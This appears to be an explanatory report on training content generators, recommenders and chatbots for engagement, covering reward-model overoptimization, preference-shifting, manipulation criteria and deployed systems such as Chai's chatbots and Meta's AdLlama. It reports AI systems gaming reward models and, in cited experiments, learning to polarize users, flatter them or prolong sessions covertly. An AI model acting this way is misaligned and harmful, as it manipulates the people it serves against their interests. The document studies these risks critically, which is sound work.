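The case where the formula fails shows how a catalogue limits selection. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability 0.5, selection can at most choose the better one every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. For a catalogue of a billion equally likely items, the limit is 20.7 nats. The limit is far higher for text, which has many more possible outputs. Kwa and colleagues put the number of token sequences in their setting at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰.

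Whether the extra distance does harm again depends on the error. In the example with only normal error, the best π gives the user a gain in value equal to the square root of the KL divergence, so the gain is 2 at four nats and 3 at nine. Weakening the penalty always helps the user here. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, then value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

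With a heavy tail, the KL penalty hardly restrains training. Suppose the chance of a score above t under the original model is 1/t³, so that one output in a trillion scores above 10,000. If training makes such outputs appear once in every hundred, the average score rises by about 100 or more, for a KL divergence of only 0.22 nats, slightly more than that of picking the better of two outputs. Training could get the same increase for 0.003 nats by making one output in 10,000 score above a million. Under the normal distribution in the earlier example, raising the average score by 100 would take 2,500 nats. Either way, with the heavy tail, at least 99% of the outputs are as they were before, so the typical user gains almost nothing.

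Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models that predict human approval. The scores of tens of thousands of outputs looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring text using the reward model's gradients, which indicate how the score would respond to small changes in the input. The best text this search found had a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁸² under the language model, so sampling would never have found it, but its score was unimpressive. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and raise the average score by less than 0.03, a small gain for such a large change. This result applies only to these reward models. The test did not cover engagement, and this kind of search can't rule out higher-scoring text that it missed.

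A generator differs from a larger catalogue because training can move it toward higher-scoring content in steps. Suppose a trick combines twelve features, each present in one output in ten, so that the whole trick appears in one output in a trillion. A company that only samples from its generator will need about a trillion samples to find it, which is no better than waiting for someone to upload it. If each feature raises the score a little by itself, training can pick them up one at a time, with perhaps ten samples for each, or 120 in all. If the features only work together, this advantage disappears. A generator can surely produce the worst content, in the sense that some sequence of tokens or pixels would constitute it, but whether training finds it depends on whether slightly manipulative content already scores slightly better.

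### What happened when OpenAI increased the pressure

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the classic experiment on too much optimization in 2022. They studied how the true quality of a model's answers changes as it optimizes a flawed reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

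The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

In these formulas, α describes the initial gain and β the eventual loss (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). If, for example, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is 0.99 for the best of 16 and 1.25, close to its peak, for the best of 1,000, then falls to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, which makes the fit more convincing.

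Larger proxy models and more training data improved gold scores and delayed the decline. A larger language model didn't make the decline worse, though the researchers compared only two sizes. The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to get similar results, so the same number of nats doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under both methods.

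Regressional Goodhart alone cannot explain the fall, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues, who had found light tails, think the proxy's error depended on the answer's quality. Under both explanations, language models are closer to the table's last column than to its first.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which Kuaishou used for OneRec, even though these methods don't need a separate reward model. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a human-written one, and correcting for answer length did not eliminate the decline in quality. According to the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, other researchers have shown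 that a rise followed by a fall is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that select among finished outputs. The survey also calls the decline a "structural guarantee", which is too strong, because the theorem about independent, light-tailed errors describes a case in which quality never declines.

### Learning from one viewer at a time

A popular video in a catalogue collects millions of reactions, but a video generated for one person may have a single viewer, who might swipe it away for reasons unrelated to the video. Feedback therefore seems less likely to guide a generator to anything very specific.

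A reward model partly solves this problem by pooling reactions to many similar outputs. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and beyond that point they improved with more data. Their labels had no noise, so a company learning from clicks would need more comparisons. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two styles of reply takes about 1,600 users in each group. That is a small test for a large platform, so a company can learn a lot about what holds people's attention in general. Learning what holds one particular person's attention is harder, because that person produces a limited number of reactions a day.

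The lack of data is most serious for unusual content. Strong optimization pushes a generator towards outputs that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's predictions are least reliable. A generator trained hard against a fixed reward model might therefore produce videos that have a high predicted watch time but bore viewers.

This would protect users only for a while. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment corresponds to actual engagement here, so the decline they measured would mean less watch time. The company would notice, collect reactions to the new videos and retrain the reward model. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the optimization into k rounds, with fresh data for each, would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues cites later evidence that repeated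 retraining slows the decline, with smaller gains each time.

But this retraining only corrects the reward model's mistakes about engagement. The data don't show whether people were glad to have watched, so retraining doesn't narrow the gap between engagement and the user's good. A more accurate reward model would make the generator better at exploiting that gap. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their experiment, which leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

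### Filters and caps

Platforms already remove or demote some content, and a filter could in principle remove the extremes before anyone sees them. In the example with harmful tricks, a perfect filter would give the same results as the column with only normal error. If the filter instead misses one trick in a hundred, one trick remains in every 100,000 items. The user then gains 2.18 from a search of 10,000 items, compared with a loss of 3 without the filter. In a search of a million items, the optimizer almost always selects a trick that the filter missed, and the user is back at −3. A filter with a fixed error rate therefore protects users only up to a certain search size, which a stronger optimizer reaches sooner.

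A filter can also block only what it can recognize. Violence and nudity are comparatively easy to define, but a chatbot's reply that ends with a question just as the user was about to leave breaks no obvious rule and may be harmless in most conversations. If a company trains its generator on whatever passes the filter, training will favour content like this reply.

Companies could also cap the score itself. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, because no single output can then receive an enormous score. A video platform might count only the first twenty minutes of a session, so that training would not reward keeping someone watching all night. The cap would have to suit the product, because clipping a reward can misstate the goal in a new way. It also would not prevent tricks that work within the first twenty minutes.

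## Content that changes what the user wants

A system that searches for high-scoring content usually takes the user's tastes as given, but it can also raise its score by changing them. It is easier to keep someone watching if they love true-crime videos than if they have no strong interests. Turning a user with no strong interests into a true-crime fan therefore raises engagement, even if the system gets no better at finding or making good content.

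A preference shift is a change in what a user wants or rewards, caused by the system's outputs. Not every preference shift is bad. For example, a music service causes one when it introduces someone to jazz.

### A two-period example

Suppose an app picks one kind of content to show a user both today and tomorrow. Neutral content doesn't change the user's tastes and gets 0.5 points of engagement each day. Preference-shifting content gets only 0.4 today, because the user doesn't like it much yet, but seeing it gives the user a taste for it, so it gets 0.8 tomorrow.

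| Content | Today | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Preference-shifting | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A system that optimizes one day's engagement picks the neutral content, while a system that optimizes the two-day total picks the content that shifts what the user wants. If tomorrow's engagement counts γ times as much as today's, that content still has the higher total whenever 0.4 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true for any γ above one third.

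A longer-term metric can therefore strengthen the incentive to change the user. This is awkward, because longer-term metrics are also a remedy for clickbait. A misleading headline wins a click today and costs trust tomorrow, so a system scored on both days can learn to avoid it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, write that platforms such as YouTube and Meta seemed to be considering long-term metrics partly for this reason. They warn that the switch makes room for slower forms of manipulation, which are harder to detect.

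The table doesn't show whether the change is bad. The engagement figures would be the same whether the preference-shifting content was conspiracy videos or an introduction to opera.

### When influence becomes manipulation

Carroll and colleagues find four criteria in existing accounts of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. Of the two optimizers, only the two-day one has this incentive. A system with the incentive may still not act on it if training was too short or the data too sparse for it to learn how.

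Intent separates a systematic pattern from an accident, such as when a system trying out content at random happens to show someone upsetting videos. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective. They stress that attributing intent in this sense implies nothing about the system's moral status and doesn't excuse its designers. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

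Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Harm is the hardest criterion to apply, because people disagree about which changes in someone's views are harmful.

Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion mainly in being covert. According to Carroll and colleagues, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. They treat deception, which aims to create a false belief, as one kind of manipulation. Manipulation can also use the truth, as when someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that persuasion can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation often bypasses that scrutiny. Some cases are hard to classify. A gruesome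 picture on a cigarette packet, for example, gives smokers no new information, but it isn't clearly manipulative.

Education changes people on purpose, usually with their knowledge and at their request. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't affect what students believe. They therefore reject definitions that count all intentional influence as manipulation. Tastes also often change without anyone planning it. A listener may grow to like a song after a radio station plays it several times, even though nobody chose the song for that effect.

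### Short-sighted training may not be enough

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that training the system only on immediate engagement, the simple safeguard that the two-day example suggests, can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender can do this by changing what its users like or by driving some of them away, and either change can make the remaining clicks easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive to cause this shift "hidden" if the algorithm behaves as if the incentive did not exist.

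In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, "defect" and "cooperate". Defecting raises its reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. Cooperating is like showing preference-shifting content, since it gives up some reward now for a larger gain later. An agent trained only on its current reward should always defect, and with ordinary training the agents almost always learned to defect.

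The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many agents learned to cooperate, even though each still trained only on its current reward. An agent that was cooperating had probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tended to have a higher reward at selection time. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more common. Agents trained with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes learned to cooperate without any selection.

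Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article always increased that user's interest in the topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. With population-based training, which selects among recommenders, the recommender learned to predict clicks faster, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The researchers built these responses to articles into the simulation, so it provides no evidence about how easily real people change. But it shows that selecting among recommenders can increase the change even when the stated objective stays the same.

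The paper proposed moving agents between copies of the environment, so that no agent benefits from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Companies select in a similar way when they use A/B tests to choose between versions of a recommender. Meta's search for the best ranking settings can last more than a month, which leaves time for users' tastes to change. Carroll and colleagues (2023) warn that repeated retraining and tuning could favour long-term manipulation even when each model optimizes a short-term metric.

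### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that openly optimize long-term engagement. In their causal diagram, a recommendation affects the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, which determine the reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can get more reward by influencing those opinions. The system "exploits" it if, in some situations, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations could not change anyone's opinions.

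Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender to see whether it would learn this. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and trained on five types of user. The "strong left" type, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing recommendations and 10% of the others. In the simulation, seeing content from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on content from their own side, a rule based loosely on research about social media users.

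The Q-learning recommender developed a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested their reactions to left-wing and centrist content. It then showed them mostly right-wing content, which they rarely clicked on but which pushed them further left. In the second half, it showed them the left-wing content that they had become more likely to click on. It used the reverse strategy for right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom the rule did not polarize, content that matched their initial tastes.

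A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Tampering therefore gained the system little, but the system still learned to do it each time the researchers repeated the training.

The researchers built the polarizing effect into the simulation, so the result shows that an algorithm can find and use such an effect where one exists, but not that any real feed does so.

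### Penalizing preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting a recommender's effect on users' preferences before releasing it. They trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen, and used it to simulate how the users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They compared the results with the users' initial preferences and with how their preferences would have developed under random recommendations. They called the second "natural preference shifts".

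The test used simulated users because researchers cannot observe real people's preferences directly. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, measured against three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences it produced | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizes the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimizes the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
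| Optimizes the long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest when its choices were judged by the preferences users had developed while using it, but slightly below zero when judged by their initial preferences.

The penalty changed this dramatically, but the penalized system was trained on the same three measures that appear in the table, so its better total is unsurprising. It also lost about 30% of engagement, which the paper describes as slight, though most companies would disagree. The researchers also deliberately chose a setting in which long-term optimization would lead to manipulation. More encouragingly, a penalized system trained entirely on the neural network's predictions did almost as well when they tested it on the simulated users.

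### Which preferences should count

A penalty needs some standard for judging the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked which of a person's successive preferences a system should satisfy. Their model gives the user a reward function R that depends on a "cognitive state" θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and the same content x can then have a different value. Three natural objectives are

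current preferences: sum over all periods t of R(xₜ, judged by θ at time t)

initial preferences: sum over all periods t of R(xₜ, judged by θ at the start)

final preferences: sum over all periods t of R(xₜ, judged by θ at the end)

Suppose that in the two-day example, the user would value the preference-shifting content at 0.4 on each day under their original preferences and at 0.8 on each day under their changed preferences.

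| Objective | Neutral content | Preference-shifting content |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Initial preferences | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Final preferences | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Engagement-based systems that optimize over time come closest to using current preferences, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to believe them if he did. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that, so over three or more periods it scores highest by converting him.

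They also prove a more general result for a user who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best the system could achieve without it, then a system that optimizes current preferences over a long enough period will always cause the change. If the change reduces reward by c at first and increases it by g in each later period, the total gain exceeds the initial loss after more than c/g later periods. A stronger initial objection from the user only increases the number of periods needed.

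Using initial preferences can trap people, though it seems safer. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him and pull him back if he began to doubt them. It can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

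The 2024 paper compares eight objectives. Some use the preferences the person would have developed without the system, forbid the system to alter how those preferences develop, or optimize one step at a time. Another uses whatever preferences the designers decide are correct. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

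Their most cautious proposal lets the system act only if, under every set of preferences the user might come to have, the user would rate the results at least as highly as those of doing nothing. This rule can allow influence, but for Bob the only policy that satisfies it is to do nothing.

### What conversation adds to ranking

A ranker influences people by choosing what to show them. It can show someone more articles against vaccination, but it cannot write one that answers a doubt they just expressed. A chatbot can write an argument that addresses the doubt, find out which part failed to convince the user, and try another. It can also learn about the user much faster. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender took about a quarter of each session to work out the user's politics, which a chatbot could ask about directly.

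A generator can also supply intermediate steps that a catalogue lacks. A feed limited to existing videos can lead someone gradually from fitness to dangerous dieting only if it has videos for each stage in between, whereas a generator can make something only slightly more extreme than the last thing the person accepted.

Changing a user's preferences can also raise engagement sooner in a conversation than in a feed. In a feed, changing someone's tastes may take weeks, so mainly long-term metrics reward it. In a 40-message conversation, a chatbot has 20 turns to influence the user, and a reward based on session length covers all of them. Optimizing for session length, which a company might consider a short-term metric, could therefore train a chatbot to make users anxious in the first few turns if anxious users stay longer.

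When a chatbot is trained on user approval, even a single reply can be rewarded for changing what the user wants, because the user rates it after reading it, when it may already have changed their standards or beliefs. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to optimizing for the preferences users end up with, an objective that can reward manipulation even in one step. They suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people or sound more authoritative than they should. Experiments that train chatbots on user feedback can test this idea directly.

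Chatbots can influence users through arguments, which people also use to persuade each other honestly. A user can ask a chatbot for its evidence and check it, which is harder to do with the order of posts in a feed. But the influence is less covert only if the user also understands why the chatbot chose that argument. For example, training can select a sound argument for staying subscribed because it works on lonely people.

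### A tutor, a companion and a feed

A language tutor that adapts to its student meets at least two of the four criteria, because its developers reward it for changing what the student knows and it plans lessons to have that effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test would probably flag it too, since it would choose different lessons if lessons had no effect on students. Their test detects planned influence, whether or not that influence is manipulative. The tutor is not manipulative because the student asked for the change and understands what the lessons are for. But if the company rewards the tutor for daily use, it might learn to make students feel guilty about missing a day, which they did not consent to by asking to learn a language.

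A flattering AI companion is harder to judge. Suppose a company trains it to prolong conversations, and it learns to praise whatever the user says. After some months, the user finds ordinary friends too critical. The incentive is clear, and if the praise increases whenever the user seems about to leave, that is good evidence of intent. The user can see the compliments but may not know that training favoured them because they prolong conversations. If so, the influence is covert, and calling it manipulation seems right. A user who wanted constant praise and understood why the companion gave it could more plausibly be said to have chosen it. Harm is less clear, because the user has changed and now likes praise they might once have objected to.

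Two versions of the feed that slowly radicalizes its viewers could show one person exactly the same videos. The first makes viewers angrier because it has learned that angrier viewers watch more. The second only predicts the next click, but each click makes a slightly more extreme video the best prediction. The first version exploits user tampering, while the second would recommend much the same videos even if viewers' opinions could not change. Only the first meets the intent criterion, although both have the same effect on the viewer.

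The two versions still call for different remedies. Reducing how far ahead the system optimizes could help with the first but would do little for the second, which already optimizes only one step ahead. Fixing the second requires a different score or limits on what the system can recommend. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that the second could also turn into something like the first if the company keeps whichever variants retain the most viewers.

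### The missing neutral baseline

Measuring a preference shift seems to require knowing what the user would have wanted without the system. Arguably, no neutral answer exists, since families, schools, friends and advertisers all shape what people want. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge much of this difficulty in their 2023 paper. The baseline could be a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed, and each could give a different result. People can also become more extreme without a recommender, and penalizing the system for departing from that "natural" path would then discourage it from helping them.

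Generated content makes the problem worse. A random feed draws on an existing catalogue, but it is hard to define a random conversation with a companion chatbot.

The objection is a good reason to distrust any claim that a system has distorted someone's true preferences, but other comparisons are still useful. A company can A/B test two versions of a chatbot and measure how users' opinions or habits change, without assuming that either version is neutral. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test doesn't require neutral preferences either, because it checks whether the system chose its content for the effect on the user. The test would be hard to apply to a real product because nobody can make real users immune to influence, but developers could train a second system on simulated users whose preferences never change.

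Companies can also ask users directly. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them after a change whether they approve of it. If someone wanted the change beforehand and still approves of it afterwards, there is little need for a neutral baseline. If the two answers conflict, someone has to decide which counts, and a company that profits from the later answer has a reason to prefer it.

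## How generators are trained on clicks, ratings and retention

A company that wants to train a generator on its users' behaviour first has to turn that behaviour into scores. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Show users the generator's outputs and log what they do next.
2. Label each output good or bad according to those actions.
3. Train a reward model to predict the labels.
4. Use the reward model to pick the best of several new outputs, or to update the generator itself.
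5. Release the result and start again with the new logs.

Picking the best of several outputs leaves the generator unchanged and is quick to set up, but the company has to generate all of them to show one. Updating the generator takes more work at first but then adds no computation per output.

### Chai's chatbots

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company applied the loop to GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. Chai had fine-tuned the model on novels because training on ordinary conversations made its replies bland.

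The labels came from users' behaviour, so nobody had to rate anything. Under one rule, a reply was good if the user went on to send at least two more messages. Under another, it was bad if the user pressed the button that requests a different reply. A third rule required a reply to pass both tests. Suppose a user retries the second of five replies and leaves after the fifth:

| Rule | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
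|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | good | good | good | bad | bad |
| No retry | good | bad | good | good | good |
| Both | good | bad | good | bad | bad |

The first rule labels the last two replies as bad even if the user left for an unrelated reason, such as a train arriving. These chance errors matter less as the data grow. But the rule also labels a reply as bad when it answers the user's question and they leave satisfied, and more data won't correct that.

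Chai trained small reward models on up to 24 million labelled replies. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the user saw the one with the highest score. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added about 5. Choosing from 16 candidates instead of four made conversations another 14% longer. Chai stayed with four because extra candidates needed more computing time and could slow the replies, and each second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

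The main test lasted 30 days and compared three reward models with no reward model, using separate groups of about 10,000 new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| No retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. A user who retries is rejecting a particular reply, so a retry is close to an approval signal. Avoiding rejected replies seems to have brought more users back than prolonging the chat. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

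According to the study's abstract, conversations grew up to 70% longer, which "translates to" a rise of over 30% in retention. However, in the test behind the 30% figure, the reward model lengthened conversations by only 17%, and the largest gain in any of the paper's tables is 51%. Chai was also reporting on its own product, in a draft that still has "X%" in place of some results. The company released its models and anonymized conversations, so outsiders can check the reward models but not the A/B tests.

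Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages, because some were so long that the average length would not converge. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Because of the cutoff, the results can't show whether the reward model produced more of these very long conversations, which are the most worrying kind. Free users were also limited to 70 messages a day, so longer conversations would bring more of them to the point where they had to pay.

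Chai has continued to optimize its chatbots for engagement. Chai Research dates the release of its best-of-four system to March 2023. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version in which three chatbots take turns at random, each still using the engagement reward model to pick its replies. In a 30-day test, the blend retained more users than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Lu and colleagues concede that retention may not match what is "of true interest", but the alternative they offer is time spent per visitor. On its *Applied Research* page, Chai Research also lists DPO, which updates the generator itself, among its methods, and names monetization and engagement as the metrics that improve with better AI.

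### Advertising text

Advertising is well suited to training generators on behaviour because advertisers already measure clicks and often test several versions of an advertisement. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisers' text. The advertiser types a first version, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser can run up to five texts. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing texts more often.

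The training data came from advertisers who had tried several human-written texts with the same picture and audience. Meta formed about 7 million pairs of these texts and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times the advertisement appeared) as better. The reward model trained on these pairs identified the text with the higher rate in 57% of unseen pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

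Meta then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write texts with high scores. It penalized the model for moving far from the original and for length, since the model tended to write too much. The score kept rising, but after a while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues had measured in the laboratory. To avoid it, Meta chose a version of the model from partway through training, using a second reward model and a small number of human judgments.

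In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%, so the true effect could be small. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, so part of the gain may have come from giving Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from.

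### Advertising images and video

Researchers have done similar work on images. *AdSEE* (2023) reports a five-day test on the Chinese app QQ Browser in 2022, in which 250 pictures with an edited style had a higher click rate than the originals. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) goes further by training the image generator with a reward model for clicks. Its first online test ran for a week, covered 44 product categories and collected over 10 million impressions. In another test, with over 60 million impressions, adding the generated images raised click-through rates by 2%.

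Choosing better among existing images can achieve gains of a similar size. In month-long tests on the shopping site Taobao, the selection method in *Creative4U* (2025) raised click-through rates by 1.3% to 2.4% over an earlier one. The baselines differ too much for a close comparison, but a generator's gain over a weak baseline could partly come from better choices among familiar designs.

*AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends click training to video advertisements on TikTok. A model that reads text and video picks a strategy, such as changing the music or remixing clips, and writes instructions for a separate video generator and editing tools. ByteDance trained only this model, which fits Karpathy's guess that rewriting the prompts might be enough.

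To collect cleaner data, ByteDance set aside some traffic and showed users twelve videos per product at random instead of using the usual ranking. Once each video had at least 1,000 impressions, the videos with the highest and lowest click-through rates for each product became a training pair. This produced a million pairs in a month, and the reward model learned to pick the video with the higher click-through rate 61% of the time.

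Some of these labels are probably due to chance. If twelve equally good videos each have a true click rate of 3% and get 1,000 impressions each, they will average about 30 clicks, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The "best" video will typically get about 39 clicks and the "worst" about 21.

Bu and colleagues also note that a video can do well online even if it is clickbait or has visual glitches. They therefore trained a second reward model on 10,000 pairs of videos where three human judges agreed on the better one, and gave it 40% of the weight in the score for the instructions. In the online test, training on feedback raised the click-through rate by 2.72% and the rate at which clicks led to conversions, such as purchases, by 2.63%, compared with the same system before that training.

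Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, describe a system at Kuaishou that joins the recommender to the generator. It predicts a user's interests as semantic IDs, with some codes for content and others for style. OneRec would use such codes to find an existing video, but this system can also turn them into a new one. The training reward is, in simplified form,

reward = user feedback − a × (shortfall in interest match) − b × (shortfall in quality)

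A shortfall is zero once the video passes a threshold, so further quality doesn't increase the reward, while more clicks always do. Cheng and colleagues call real feedback "sparse and delayed", so they add engagement predictions from Kuaishou's ranking models. This gives the generator more to learn from, but it also lets it exploit the ranking models' mistakes.

Kuaishou's system takes about three minutes to make a video, which is too long for someone scrolling through a feed, so the company prepares videos in advance and stores them by semantic ID. If none matches a user's predicted interests, the user gets the nearest available video while the system queues a closer match for later. Users with the same semantic IDs can therefore receive the same video, which makes the videos less personal than a conversation with a chatbot.

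The full system raised advertising revenue by 1.87% over Kuaishou's earlier generative recommender. Cheng and colleagues credit this to personalized video generation, but in their results the new semantic IDs alone raised revenue by 0.90%. Generation and its accompanying training account for only about half of the gain.

### Comparing the signals

Each signal has a different weakness as a training target.

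| Signal | Delay | Main source of noise | A way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or stars | Seconds | Few users rate, and most ratings are high | Flatter the user |
| Click | Seconds | Clicks are rare and depend on the audience | Promise more than the content delivers |
| Session length | Minutes to hours | People leave for unrelated reasons | Delay the answer or end on a question |
| Return visit | A day to a month | The cause could be any earlier output, or none | Build a habit or leave a story unfinished |

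Approval signals arrive quickly, and OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in training ChatGPT. But at Chai, 84% of star ratings were the maximum of four, and the useful information was mostly in the rare low ratings. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while models trained to predict ratings of at least two or at least three stars increased it by 9% to 10%.

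Even explicit reactions can be ambiguous. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a language model to predict how a person would react to a video. The model's prompt includes warnings that someone who enjoys a video may save or share it without pressing "like", and that comments often express sympathy or politeness instead of interest in the video. The timing of a reaction can help in interpreting it. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a ranking system that gives extra weight to likes that come late in a video, after the viewer has seen more of it.

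Rewarding return visits discourages clickbait, but improvements in return visits are hard to measure. The same ranking system improved a seven-day retention measure by about 0.16% in tests that ran for a month with tens of millions of daily users in each group. Chai's much larger effects were detectable with groups of 10,000, but most mature products can't expect gains of that size.

Satisfaction and return visits are also only loosely related. McAlister, Jewell and Huberty (2026), in *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support*, found that satisfaction with a session predicted returning, with an odds ratio of 1.34. That is the difference between a 50% and a 57% chance of returning.

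A company can train on a fast signal and use a slow one to decide what to release. Chai, for example, trained reward models on immediate behaviour and then put the most promising ones through a 30-day retention test. As in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, this selection could give a chatbot habits that draw people back over weeks, even if it was trained only to get the user's next message.

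### What companies have deployed

Published evidence of generators in production covers Chai's chatbots and several kinds of advertisement. The steps that would make the feedback loop faster and more personal are mostly proposals. Irvine and colleagues left repeated retraining of both the chatbot and the reward model to future work. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama on a single batch of old advertisements, and suggest feeding the results of its own texts back into training so that it could discover new formats. Advertisers had to approve each text, a check that would disappear if the model published directly.

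Kuaishou comes closest to a continuous loop. It updates its interest model on streaming data and its video-making models periodically, and it hopes to generate videos on the spot. Cheng and colleagues designed the system to also make ordinary videos when the product information is left out, but they tested it online only with advertisements. Simulated users could speed up training further, but the generator would then be trained on the simulator's errors in predicting how people respond.

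### What a click leaves out

People click on an ad before they see the page it leads to. *DeepGen* (2022), about a system that writes search ads for Microsoft's Bing, reports how often users press "back" within 20 seconds of clicking, which it treats as a sign of dissatisfaction. This rate rose by 5.27% in one comparison and 1.82% in another. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to train on. AdLlama attracted more clicks in their test, which does not establish that customers bought more.

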